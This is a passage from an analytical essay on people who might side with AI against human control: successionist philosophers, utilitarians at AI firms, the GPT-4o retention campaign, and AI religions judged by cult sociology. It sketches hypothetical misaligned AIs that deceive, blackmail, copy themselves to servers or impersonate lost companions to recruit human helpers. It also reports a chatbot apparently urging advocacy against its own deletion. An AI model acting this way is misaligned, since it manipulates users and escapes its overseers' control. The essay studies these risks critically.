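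Much of the philosophical argument is a defense of the fourth premise. Suppose a country burns coal for a century. The policy changes where people live and whom they meet, so different children are born. Those who suffer in the hotter world can't say they would have been better off without the policy, because they would not have existed. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we must be comparing whole possible populations, and that if it is wrong to choose the worse-off population, we also have reason to choose the better-off one.

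One could resist this by arguing that we must avoid harming future beings but don't have to benefit them. A landlord mustn't leave asbestos in a flat for the next tenant, whoever that turns out to be, but he doesn't have to install a sauna. Shiller replies that harms and benefits have to be measured against a default future, and there isn't one when everything depends on what we do. He adds that if future benefits had no weight, we could hardly adopt any long-term policy, since most do some harm. This last point is a good reason to let benefits offset harms, but a much weaker reason to think that benefits to beings who don't exist yet could call for a species to end itself.

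He also answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life richer. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures the most beneficial imperfections, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it is probably easier to build good minds from scratch, and improved humans would still need a lot of farmland. The third is that diversity would be lost. He replies that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He concedes a lot with this last suggestion, because the species would then survive and the dispute would be over how many humans there should be.

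The premise that people would sacrifice little looks like the weakest. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we value depends on our expecting others to come after us. Artificial successors would console only some of us. Voluntary extinction would also need nearly unanimous agreement among more than 8 billion people. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species range from about 150 to 40,000, so one town that refused might be enough. Without that agreement, anyone pursuing extinction would have to coerce the holdouts, which Shiller forbids.

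### Preferring one's own kind

*Should The Future Be Human?* tests the charge of speciesism by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. The essay suggests that even Page would probably want us to stop them with a computer virus if we could. It argues that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and that people have rights to life, liberty and property even if their attackers are cleverer.

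That argument deals with conquest, but in Shiller's scenario humans would invite the AIs in, and the AIs would wait for us to die of old age. The best argument against a peaceful replacement may be that people can reasonably care about things that already exist. Few people think Welsh should die out because somebody could design a language that is easier to learn. A successionist can answer that a language doesn't compete for resources with beings who could be happy, and that enough happiness would outweigh any attachment. This is a basic disagreement, and it isn't obvious that either side is making a mistake.

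AI Frontiers offers a theory called Eigenism, which holds that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. This permits a mother to put her child before a stranger, and humanity to put itself before AI. But someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day may feel, and in some sense be, more closely connected to it than to a stranger on another continent. Unless Eigenism defines connection in a way that excludes this, it could give that person a reason to side with the chatbot, contrary to the theory's purpose.

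### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks humanity should willingly hand the future to an AI only if it is valuable enough to be a "worthy successor". Above all, it should be conscious and keep expanding what he calls "potentia", roughly the powers by which living things survive and develop new forms of value. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, he thinks it would be petty to tie all value to human chromosomes.

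It is sensible to require consciousness. It was also the condition for stepping aside in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees. Potentia is harder to defend as a basic good. A tumour that evolves resistance to a drug has gained a new power to survive, but nobody considers that good. If only some powers are good, we need another standard to identify them.

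In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI attended. The organisers admitted a journalist on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella's talk drew loud applause, and he and a couple of dozen guests then went to a hotel, where people discussed the end of humanity.

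Carson's presence shows that people could attend without agreeing, and Faggella's remark was a host's impression of the room rather than a count. Some guests may have worried about their jobs. AI Frontiers recounts that Michael Druggan, who had posted accelerationist opinions while working at xAI, soon announced that he had lost his job there over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer quoted by Landymore, thinks that few people hold successionist beliefs but that those who do are in very influential positions.

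### Utilitarians inside AI companies

An essay in AI Frontiers treats people who would never attend such an event as the greater worry. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. Critics have long objected to this view with the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from everything that, under total utilitarianism, it should have everything. An AI that felt far more pleasure per watt than a human could be a real utility monster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman call such beings "super-beneficiaries", and have discussed a compromise that would give them 99.99% of resources and leave humans 0.01%.

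The essay calls this life in a terrarium, though the space would be large, since 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars is 10 million, using a low estimate of 100 billion in total. The essay's better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. If they had to choose, some utilitarians might give up guaranteed human survival for a chance of vast AI happiness.

The evidence that people at AI companies would do this is weak. The essay lists marriages and points out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of two organisations central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Sharing a house is little evidence of whether someone would let humanity die, and the essay admits that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at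 the think tank Forethought, writing that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler.

According to AI Frontiers, effective altruists also hold leading positions in alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is partly reassuring, because alignment is the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, but such a job would also put someone who secretly wanted an AI to escape in a very good position to help it. A utilitarian could add that most possible misaligned AIs would not care about wellbeing at all, so utilitarianism itself gives strong reasons to prevent a takeover. The essay proposes that the US government block utilitarian influence in AI companies, which would require officials to judge employees by their moral philosophy. It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to make sure that no single employee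 could release a powerful system, whatever their beliefs.

### The comparison with parenthood

Hans Moravec gave succession its gentlest image in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for us for a time, then to seek their own fortunes as grown children do, while we faded away like aged parents. The argument behind the image is short:

1. AI will grow out of human knowledge and work, so it will be our offspring in everything but biology.
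2. Good parents want their children to surpass them, and give up control once the children have grown.
3. So we should be glad when AI surpasses us, and let go.

Sutton makes a similar comparison. In an interview that Landymore quotes, he asked whether you would want a button that could turn your child off for doing the wrong thing. Parents have no such button, but the police and courts can stop an adult who attacks people and imprison him for years. Parents also give up control gradually, after many years of seeing how the child is turning out, whereas an AI might become powerful within months of its training.

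Being someone's offspring doesn't make a person fit to rule, either. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would hesitate to hand power to a future generation we expected to be Nazis. He thought we should raise AI as good parents raise children, teaching them sound values without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but noted that parents teach honesty without first settling what true morality is.

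Sutton told him that whether we regard AIs as our offspring feels like a choice. If it is, people aren't wrong to decline. Those who accept may take on duties to AIs, as a couple does by adopting a child, but they can't make that choice for everyone else or let AIs decide other people's future.

Moravec's image also makes extinction sound more natural than it is. Parents die because their bodies wear out, whether or not they have children, but humanity has no fixed lifespan. Sutton is right that most species go extinct, but people don't usually treat that as a reason to stop protecting the ones that are left. If some other cause were certain to end humanity, artificial offspring could be a comfort and could preserve something of it. People could build them as insurance without stepping aside.

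### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that comparing AIs to children makes people too trusting, and that AIs might resemble companies just as much. If an automated PepsiCo spread across the galaxy maximising its profits, or whatever had replaced profit by then, it isn't obvious that the result would be worth anything.

In 2018 he asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to lose control to, if we had to lose it. By "unaligned" he means that an AI isn't trying to do what its operators want. He considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to produce a future at least 90% as valuable as one with an aligned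 AI.

Christiano thought some could meet it. He imagined an intelligent species that evolved inside a computer simulation of a world like ours. It would have come about much as we did, without being trained to serve us, and we might feel towards it as we would towards decent people on another planet. Asked to guess, he thought the value of flourishing unaligned AIs might make up a quarter of what we would lose by failing at alignment, but he added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

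*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people rate such AIs too low because they picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The author thinks this stereotype makes unaligned AIs seem more alien than they are likely to be. This seems right, because systems that learn from human writing may pick up some human concerns. But an AI could care about much more than paperclips and still fall far short of nine-tenths.

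Someone can doubt that AIs would be conscious and still favour handing over to them. Suppose a civilisation of AIs has a 70% chance of being conscious and, if it is, would contain ten times as much happiness as a human one. Multiplying the two gives an expected seven times as much happiness from the AIs, but this calculation ignores timing. People who stay in control can study consciousness for another century and hand over afterwards, whereas if they hand over first and the AIs feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. For a similar reason, Christiano strongly prefers aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor.

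AI might speed up medicine, so waiting could mean that some people alive today die before the cures arrive. But patients can get AI's help with research without giving it control of the world.

### Would a successionist help a misaligned AI?

Suppose the programmer from the server example is a successionist, and a misaligned AI asks him for an account on the server. He has no need to help if he thinks only that succession is inevitable, and no particular motive if he thinks only that it is permissible. To have a reason to help, he must also believe that this AI offers a better future than humans do, or a good enough chance of one, and that it is acceptable for him to take that chance on everyone's behalf.

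Shiller's argument does not support him, because it assumes that people can choose the traits of their creations, which the developers of a misaligned AI have failed to do. Faggella's standard also seems to rule out handing the future to an AI system simply on request.

Yet the demand for a worthy successor doesn't rule out every misaligned AI. A successionist may think developers and users are wrong to reject such an AI's aims. If a company wanted an obedient product and got an AI that cared about all sentient beings, a successionist might count the misalignment in the AI's favour. Some successionists consider it wrong to align AI with human values at all. For them, whether to side with an AI depends only on whether it is worthy, and the programmer has to judge that from a conversation.

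Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how little he would learn:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | worthy) / P(evidence | pretending)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI is worthy of succeeding humanity, and it then speaks movingly about the future of all conscious beings. If a worthy AI would speak like that 95% of the time and one pretending to be worthy would do so 90% of the time, the chance rises only to about 1.05%, though the listener may feel far more convinced. Christiano warned in 2018 that people would be able to build AIs optimised to seem sympathetic, and that an AI resembling PepsiCo might become better than humans at seeming human.

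Faggella's traits don't separate the two cases well. A language model has learned from a huge number of human descriptions of feelings, so it could describe an inner life convincingly whether or not it had one. As for potentia, an AI that copies itself onto new servers and acquires more computers is expanding its powers, so a successionist who looked for that trait would tend to favour the systems best at escaping.

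*Should The Future Be Human?* suggests that a desire to kill humanity is a better sign, since beings who have it are not as superior as they think. The programmer should certainly hesitate if he learned that the AI was also blackmailing the teacher, but the AI has every reason to hide this from him. Lying to its developer would be less conclusive evidence, since people have admired prisoners who lied to escape unjust captors.

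Researchers can gather more evidence by examining a system's internal workings, testing it in situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and giving it small responsibilities for years to see whether it hands them back. None of these methods can yet prove that an AI is worthy, and all of them work best while people can still inspect the system and shut it down. If the programmer opened the account, he would weaken the best available ways to find out whether he was right.

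Someone who believes AI should succeed humanity would have the strongest motive to help it take over if he thought the opportunity would never return. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control of all aspects of society. Utilitarians call this "lock-in" and release an AI capable of taking over. To someone who expected the vote to stand forever, even a 1% chance of a worthy successor might look better than none. But voters could later reverse their decision, and an AI that had taken control might never give it up.

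A threat to delete the AI would also make him feel he had to act at once. Its developer could remove much of that pressure by promising to store a copy that a later generation could revive if it proved worthy. An AI that cared about the future might accept this, since it would understand why people couldn't yet tell it from one that was only pretending to care. A pretender might accept too, but researchers could then still study it.

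## Loyalty to a particular AI system

Loyalty here means a lasting wish to protect one AI system, out of attachment to it or concern for its welfare. Some people care about one chatbot and want it to survive, often without having any view about AI in general. Most successionists, by contrast, have no existing system in mind and would hand the future to whichever AI deserved it.

Users loyal to a particular chatbot can lose it overnight if the company retires it or changes its character. Robotheists don't face this risk because they worship AI in general, which nobody can retire. Loyal users are also odd allies for people who want AI to advance, because a successionist has some reason to be pleased when a more capable model replaces an older one, while a user who loved the older one has lost something.

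Attachment to an AI system and concern for its welfare can also lead to different demands. Suppose a company offered to store a retired chatbot's files for a century but let nobody talk to it. Someone who worried only that deletion would wrong the chatbot might accept this, but someone who missed the chatbot would be no better off.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest known case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) says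 this took less than 24 hours.

The dispute continued while the model was available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A petition against this practice, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, collected 513 signatures.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity, because people who didn't pay could not choose it. Even 0.1% could be a lot of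 people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million users.

OpenAI had other reasons to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025, it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits against the company mention the model, and that critics thought its tendency to agree with vulnerable people was dangerous.

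The main petition dates from April 2025. It had just over 13,000 signatures when PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on it on 2 February, and GovTech counted 21,900 on 17 February, four days after OpenAI retired the model. Smaller petitions asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights so people could run it themselves. One of these, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), had 1,234 signatures by 14 February. Another, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), cited Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights and interview models before retiring them.

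Campaigners also tried to pressure the company through its customers and investors. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* relays a Wired report on fans in China, where ChatGPT is blocked and people use VPNs to reach it. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and some wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, both OpenAI investors. A forum post titled *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* mentions the movement's written submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and makes a similar plea for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

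The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a new proposal by a supporter who posts as BlueBeba. He wants OpenAI to release the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods, and compares this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Some people still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, but this access is ending. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version for removal on 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

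### What the campaigners wrote

Two studies have examined the campaign's posts on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and agreed closely on how to classify them. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories. Of the 611 that fitted at least one, about two in three expressed a bond.

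Many of these users were attached to a named character. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another mourned "Hugh", whom she called her best AI friend. They thought their companions could exist only on that model, which may explain why few of them discussed moving to another service.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people protest in terms of rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", about half did. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more or less likely to discuss grief or friendship. This is a correlation in a small sample from nine days, and talk of choice overlaps with talk of rights. Still, it suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. If so, advance notice should have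 helped, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced two weeks ahead. By then the campaign was organised and the loss looked permanent.

Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. About 27,500 posts made a demand, and a post could count under up to three headings:

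| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself or accept responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop switching models or altering the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more choice | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights or welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Make the replacement fairer | 12% |
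| Preserve the model long term or release its weights | 4% |

These percentages are rough. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the disputed one, to sort the reasons and demands in the posts. In a preliminary check of 200 posts, its sorting of reasons showed moderate to good agreement with a human reader's. Its sorting of demands has not been checked this way.

Even so, the campaign looks mostly like a dispute between customers and a company. The 12% who raised rights or welfare include people who meant users' rights, so presumably fewer than 12% asked for something on the model's behalf.

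### Advocates for AI rights

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) makes demands on behalf of AI systems. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) traces the group to conversations between Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and a GPT-4o chatbot he called Maya. Samadi founded UFAIR in December 2024 and lists Maya as a co-founder. The Guardian's *Can AIs suffer?* reports that the AI appeared to encourage the group's creation. Maya told the newspaper that UFAIR doesn't claim all AI is conscious but keeps watch in case one is, and that it wants to protect "beings like me from deletion, denial and forced obedience".

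UFAIR's formal requests are milder. Its press release *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025) calls for transparent deletion policies, panel reviews before companies reset or deactivate a model, a public registry of AI systems that have taken part in advocacy, and ethical frameworks that separate "non-sentient models" from those that have contributed to the public record. The release quotes Maya as saying that this "is not a demand for personhood".

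The last of these demands is confused, because whether a system has helped write a paper doesn't show whether it feels anything. The review panels are more sensible, but they would need an exception for emergencies, because a company that finds its model breaking into other people's computers can't wait for a hearing.

UFAIR also seems to have little support. Its petition, *Stop the Silent Erasure of Digital Beings*, which Maya narrates in the first person, has 183 signatures, less than 1% as many as the main GPT-4o petition. A separate group, the AI Rights Foundation, asks in its *AI Rights Charter v0.1* (2026) that an AI's identity persist through updates unless someone explicitly revokes it, and that people be able to trace an AI's actions to a specific identity record. That traceability would make AI systems easier to control.

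Some arguments for AI welfare concern AI systems in general rather than a particular chatbot. *If future AI may possess welfare interests*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that nobody is free while someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person is kind. The essay applies this idea to the power to train, copy, reset and delete any future AI with interests of its own.

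That is an ideology, and it covers more AIs than attachment does. A person who accepts the essay's argument should object to the arbitrary deletion of a rude, unpopular model that she has never used. Someone who loves Rui may not care what happens to any other AI, and many campaigners wrote about GPT-5 with contempt. UFAIR is somewhere in between. It makes general demands, but it began with one man's affection for one chatbot and centres its appeals on named characters.

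### Did they side with an AI against humans?

The campaigners sided with GPT-4o against OpenAI, but they weren't helping it act against human control. They signed petitions, wrote to investors and threatened to stop paying, all of which are lawful, and OpenAI remained free to refuse, as it did in February. None of the accounts of the campaign describes anyone trying to steal the model, or any request from GPT-4o for help escaping. Its developers didn't want it to flatter people excessively, but that behaviour is very different from evading human control.

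UFAIR comes closer to loyalty to a particular AI system, because an AI seems to have encouraged a person to speak up for it. But that only makes Samadi like the user who wrote to a company because her chatbot urged her to. It is also unclear whether the AI itself wanted this. A chatbot that tends to agree with people may say it fears deletion because the user seems to expect that answer.

The demand for open weights would have reduced human control the most, but the campaigners asked the company to make that decision itself.

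### Could loyalty turn into help?

A loyal user wants to keep her chatbot, which its developer may be about to withdraw. The programmer who opened a server account needed a theory about what AI systems are owed, but a loyal user might do the same thing without one, as people sometimes hide a friend from the police. If she believes that her companion exists only on one model and petitions have failed, she has no lawful way left to keep it. A future system could also ask her for help directly, after months of learning what persuades her. Some users who had intense relationships with a chatbot have already gone on to spread its persona by posting text meant to bring out the same character in other people's chatbots.

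Loyalty to an AI system can weaken human control over it even if nobody breaks a rule. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model doesn't have to plan this, because people defend what pleases them. In August 2025, such users got OpenAI to restore a model that critics considered unsafe, and it stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI chose to keep the model available and removed it when it wanted to, but a similar delay could be harmful if a popular model turned out to be dangerous. Legal rights for AIs could make such delays longer. *AI rights will divide us* warns that giving misaligned AIs more autonomy too quickly could end in catastrophe, though it also warns against wrongly denying rights to AIs that can suffer.

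Probably few loyal users would go further than protest. Most wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT so they could talk to it, and a copy hidden on a distant server would be useless to them unless it stayed in contact. They also had no way to free it, because OpenAI held the weights. An OpenAI employee might have been able to, but the one whose comment Wu records, a member of the technical staff who posts as "roon", called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

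Their loyalty is also hard to transfer. Rui's friend and Hugh's friend could campaign together because both characters ran on the same model, but neither had much reason to help a stranger's AI. Their feelings may have been partly an ordinary dislike of losing something familiar. In November 2026, customers also petitioned OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's old voice mode and its nine voices as an option (*Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, 2026).

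A misaligned AI without admirers of its own could try to win over another system's users by claiming to be a companion they had lost. It would need to imitate the character well. GPT-4o's users were quick to reject successors that sounded wrong, but OpenAI wasn't trying to fool them. A system that had read someone's old conversations could do a much better impression, and a person who had spent months asking for their companion back might not want to check whether it was real.

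## How new religious movements grow and fail

A new religious movement is a recently founded religious group, the kind newspapers often call a cult. Sociologists have followed many of these groups closely, and most stayed small. Nobody seems to have comparable data on devotion to AI, so this older research is the best guide to whether a group like Way of the Future could attract many people and keep them.

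### Three ways a cult can form

In *Cult Formation* (1979), which Dawson reprints in *Cults and New Religious Movements*, the sociologists William Sims Bainbridge and Rodney Stark describe three ways that cults form. They treat religion as a kind of exchange in which people want some things that nobody can supply, such as eternal life, and accept a promise instead. They call these promises "compensators" and compare them to IOUs taken on faith. A founder must invent new compensators and then persuade other people to accept them.

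In the illness model, the founder has a vision during a psychotic episode or a personal crisis. The vision meets his needs, and he believes it because it felt real. He is most likely to find followers when many people around him have similar troubles, for example after a military defeat or an epidemic. His followers' respect may help him recover. Bainbridge and Stark point out that the vast majority of mental patients never start a cult, and that some founders may look paranoid only because everyone rejected them.

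In the business model, the founder sells compensators for money, power or praise. He has usually learned how to do this in an earlier cult, and he keeps what worked there while changing superficial details. One American Rosicrucian order sold green mail-order lessons decorated with Egyptian hieroglyphics, so a rival sold red ones with Mayan hieroglyphics. Such a founder need not be a fraud, because satisfied customers may convince him that his product works.

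In the subculture model, a religious movement can form without a founder. A group sets out to achieve something very difficult, fails, and gradually replaces the goal with promises its members make to one another. The Committee for the Future, which a wealthy couple founded in 1970, wanted to plant a colony on the Moon using a leftover Saturn V rocket. When it couldn't get the support, its convention seminars turned into encounter groups, and members moved on to parapsychology and rituals of "psychic fusion". The aerospace companies and agencies that had been friendly broke off contact. Bainbridge and Stark call it "social implosion" when ties inside a group strengthen while ties to outsiders weaken.

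Levandowski looks most like the businessman, although he learned his trade in technology companies and his church took in almost no money. The subculture model may be more relevant to AI in the long run. People who spend years trying to build a superintelligence or abolish ageing want things they may never get, and many of them work and socialise together. They could drift into religion without anyone planning it. But in this model a group turns to religion after failing to get what it wants, and AI developers have recently had much success.

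### From first meeting to membership

In the early 1960s, Stark and John Lofland studied some of the first American followers of the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in Korea and whose members the press later called Moonies. In a 1965 paper, they concluded that a person became a full convert only after meeting seven conditions:

1. He has felt under strain for a long time.
2. He tends to see his problems in religious terms.
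3. He thinks of himself as a seeker, because existing churches haven't helped.
4. He meets the group at a turning point, such as a move or the loss of a job.
5. He forms a close bond with at least one member.
6. He has few close ties outside the group, or those people don't get in the way.
7. He spends time with members intensively, day after day.

Conditions like the first three are very common. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults* lists stress, a desire to belong and disillusionment with one's culture among the features that make people receptive to cults, and many people at any university probably have these features. In 1980, David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested the seven conditions on American converts to a Japanese Buddhist movement and concluded that only the close bond and the intensive contact seemed necessary.

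Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, did the best-known study of who joins and who stays. The Unification Church in Britain gave her a list of its members. She interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that anxious parents were being told the church's methods were almost irresistible. To test this claim, she tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979.

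The recruiters tried hard to win guests over. According to The Spectator's 1984 review of Barker's book, they never left a guest alone and constantly complimented everyone. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

| Stage | Out of every 1,000 workshop guests |
|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 to 100 |
| Were full-time members after one year | about 50 |
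| Were full-time members after two years | about 40 |

The one-year figure comes from a summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*. The summary also says that fewer than one in 200 visitors to a centre were still in the movement two years later. If so, most visitors never attended a workshop.

Opponents of the church replied that 4% is a lot. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies answered his call to come forward, and they then went home to their jobs, while the Moonies gave up theirs. This is a fair point about the workshops, but most recruits left voluntarily within two years, so the church stayed tiny. Barker put its British membership at under 150 when many people believed it was in the tens of thousands.

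She also learned not to trust people's impressions of a movement's size. Students in Helsinki told her that Finland had no Moonies, half an hour after she'd had coffee with five of them. Students in British Columbia told her that the province had hundreds, but there were only four, and she took a couple of days to find them. Anyone who judges the size of an AI religion by its headlines or hashtags could easily overestimate it.

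An American researcher got very similar results with 104 potential recruits to the same church. About 9% joined. Their beliefs and feelings towards the group were much the same as those of people who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group. So a person's outside ties may predict whether he will join better than his agreement with the doctrine does, whether it is Moon's or a successionist's.

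### Why demanding groups keep their members

Strict churches tell people what to eat, what to wear and how to spend their weekends, yet in the United States they have often held on to members better than relaxed churches. The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation in his 1994 article "Why Strict Churches Are Strong".

Churchgoers jointly produce much of what they get from a church, such as good singing, friendship, and help when someone is ill. Someone who attends only at Christmas enjoys these things but contributes little, which economists call free riding. Strict rules deter half-hearted people from joining. They also make other ways of spending time harder or more embarrassing, so members contribute more to the group.

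If 50 members of a congregation each give ten hours a month and another 50 each give two, the average is six hours. If a ban on alcohol drives out the less active 50, the average rises to ten, and the remaining members have a smaller but livelier church. But if the rules are so harsh that they drive out the committed members as well, nobody is left to take part.

By this reasoning, the AI churches have asked far too little of their members. Way of the Future told its followers to go back to work, and an e/acc supporter need only add "e/acc" to his profile. An AI church that told members to give up alcohol and consult the machine before every major decision would drive away most curious people, but it might keep the rest.

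### Scoring the AI movements

In 1996, Stark published ten conditions under which a new religious movement is likely to succeed. The table combines two pairs of overlapping conditions and applies the list to the two best-documented AI movements.

| Condition | Way of the Future | e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| It builds on a faith people already know | Partly: it borrowed words like "church" and "gospel", but people were to build its god | Partly: it builds on faith in progress and markets |
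| Evidence can't refute its doctrines | Partly: its god had to arrive, but had no deadline | Partly: physicists can check its physics, but not the "will of the universe" |
| It is strict, but not too strict | No | No |
| Its leaders have authority that members accept | Doubtful: the bylaws put Levandowski in charge of hardly anyone | Weak: Verdon is well known but has no office |
| It has many volunteers who recruit others | No: its three officers worked 11 hours a week between them | Partly: supporters posted a great deal online |
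| It has enough children and keeps them in the faith | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| Its religious rivals are weak and the state regulates religion lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Members are close to each other but still make friends outside | No sign of this | Partly: supporters know plenty of outsiders, but most have loose ties to each other |

Both movements clearly meet only one condition, and they meet it because they were in California. These ratings are rough judgements about movements whose fates are already known, so they don't test Stark's list. Someone who expected Way of the Future to succeed could probably have given it more favourable ratings in 2017.

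The condition about children is hard to meet. Barker later found that a large majority of the first Unificationists born into the church had left it. An AI religion that lasted for decades would face the same problem, made harder because its teenagers would have grown up with AI and might not see it as divine.

E/acc also shows that a movement can have a real effect on public debate without a congregation, which the conditions leave out. It had this effect because investors with money and political contacts liked its message. Bainbridge and Stark distinguish cult movements, which have committed members, from "audience cults", which offer people a mild thrill and have no formal membership. For most of its followers, e/acc was closer to an audience cult. Someone in an audience can repeat a slogan for years without giving anything up, so the size of the audience is a bad guide to how many people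 would take a risk for an AI.

### How fast could an AI religion grow?

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Stark calculated that 1,000 Christians in the year 40, growing by 40% a decade, would have become almost 34 million by 350, more than half the population he assumed for the Roman Empire. Growth at that rate would not have required miracles or mass conversions. He chose the rate to fit rough estimates of the number of Christians at the beginning and end of the period rather than measuring it, but the Mormons grew at a similar pace over their first century.

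Levandowski claimed a couple of thousand members when he relaunched his church in 2023. If the claim were true and the church grew as fast as early Christianity, its membership after fifty years would be

2,000 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 10,800

That would fill a small sports arena. Starting from the 342 members of the Reddit group that The Revealer found, the same growth gives about 1,840. A larger movement would need either much more time or much faster growth:

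| Membership, starting from 2,000 | Time needed at 40% a decade | Yearly growth needed to get there in 50 years | Yearly growth needed to get there in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,800 | 50 years | 3.4% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 116 years | 8.1% | 48% |
| 1 million | 185 years | 13% | 86% |

Even 40% a decade is a generous assumption, because Christianity and Mormonism are rare successes and most new religions never come close. To grow, a movement must also replace the members who leave. Suppose half of all members left every two years, roughly as new Moonies did. A church of 2,000 would lose about 590 people in a year and would have to recruit about 650 to grow by 3.4%. If one workshop guest in ten joined, it would need 6,500 guests a year, several times as many as Barker tracked around London. Long-standing members usually leave less often than new ones, so the church would need fewer guests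 than this, but hosting them would still take a lot of work.

Online movements can grow much faster than this for a while. A chatbot app can gain a million users in a week, and growth of 86% a year would be slow for one. But an app's users are an audience or, at best, customers, and they can leave just as quickly. Stark's rate describes people who changed their religion, mostly because friends and relatives already had, which is slower because friendships take time to form.

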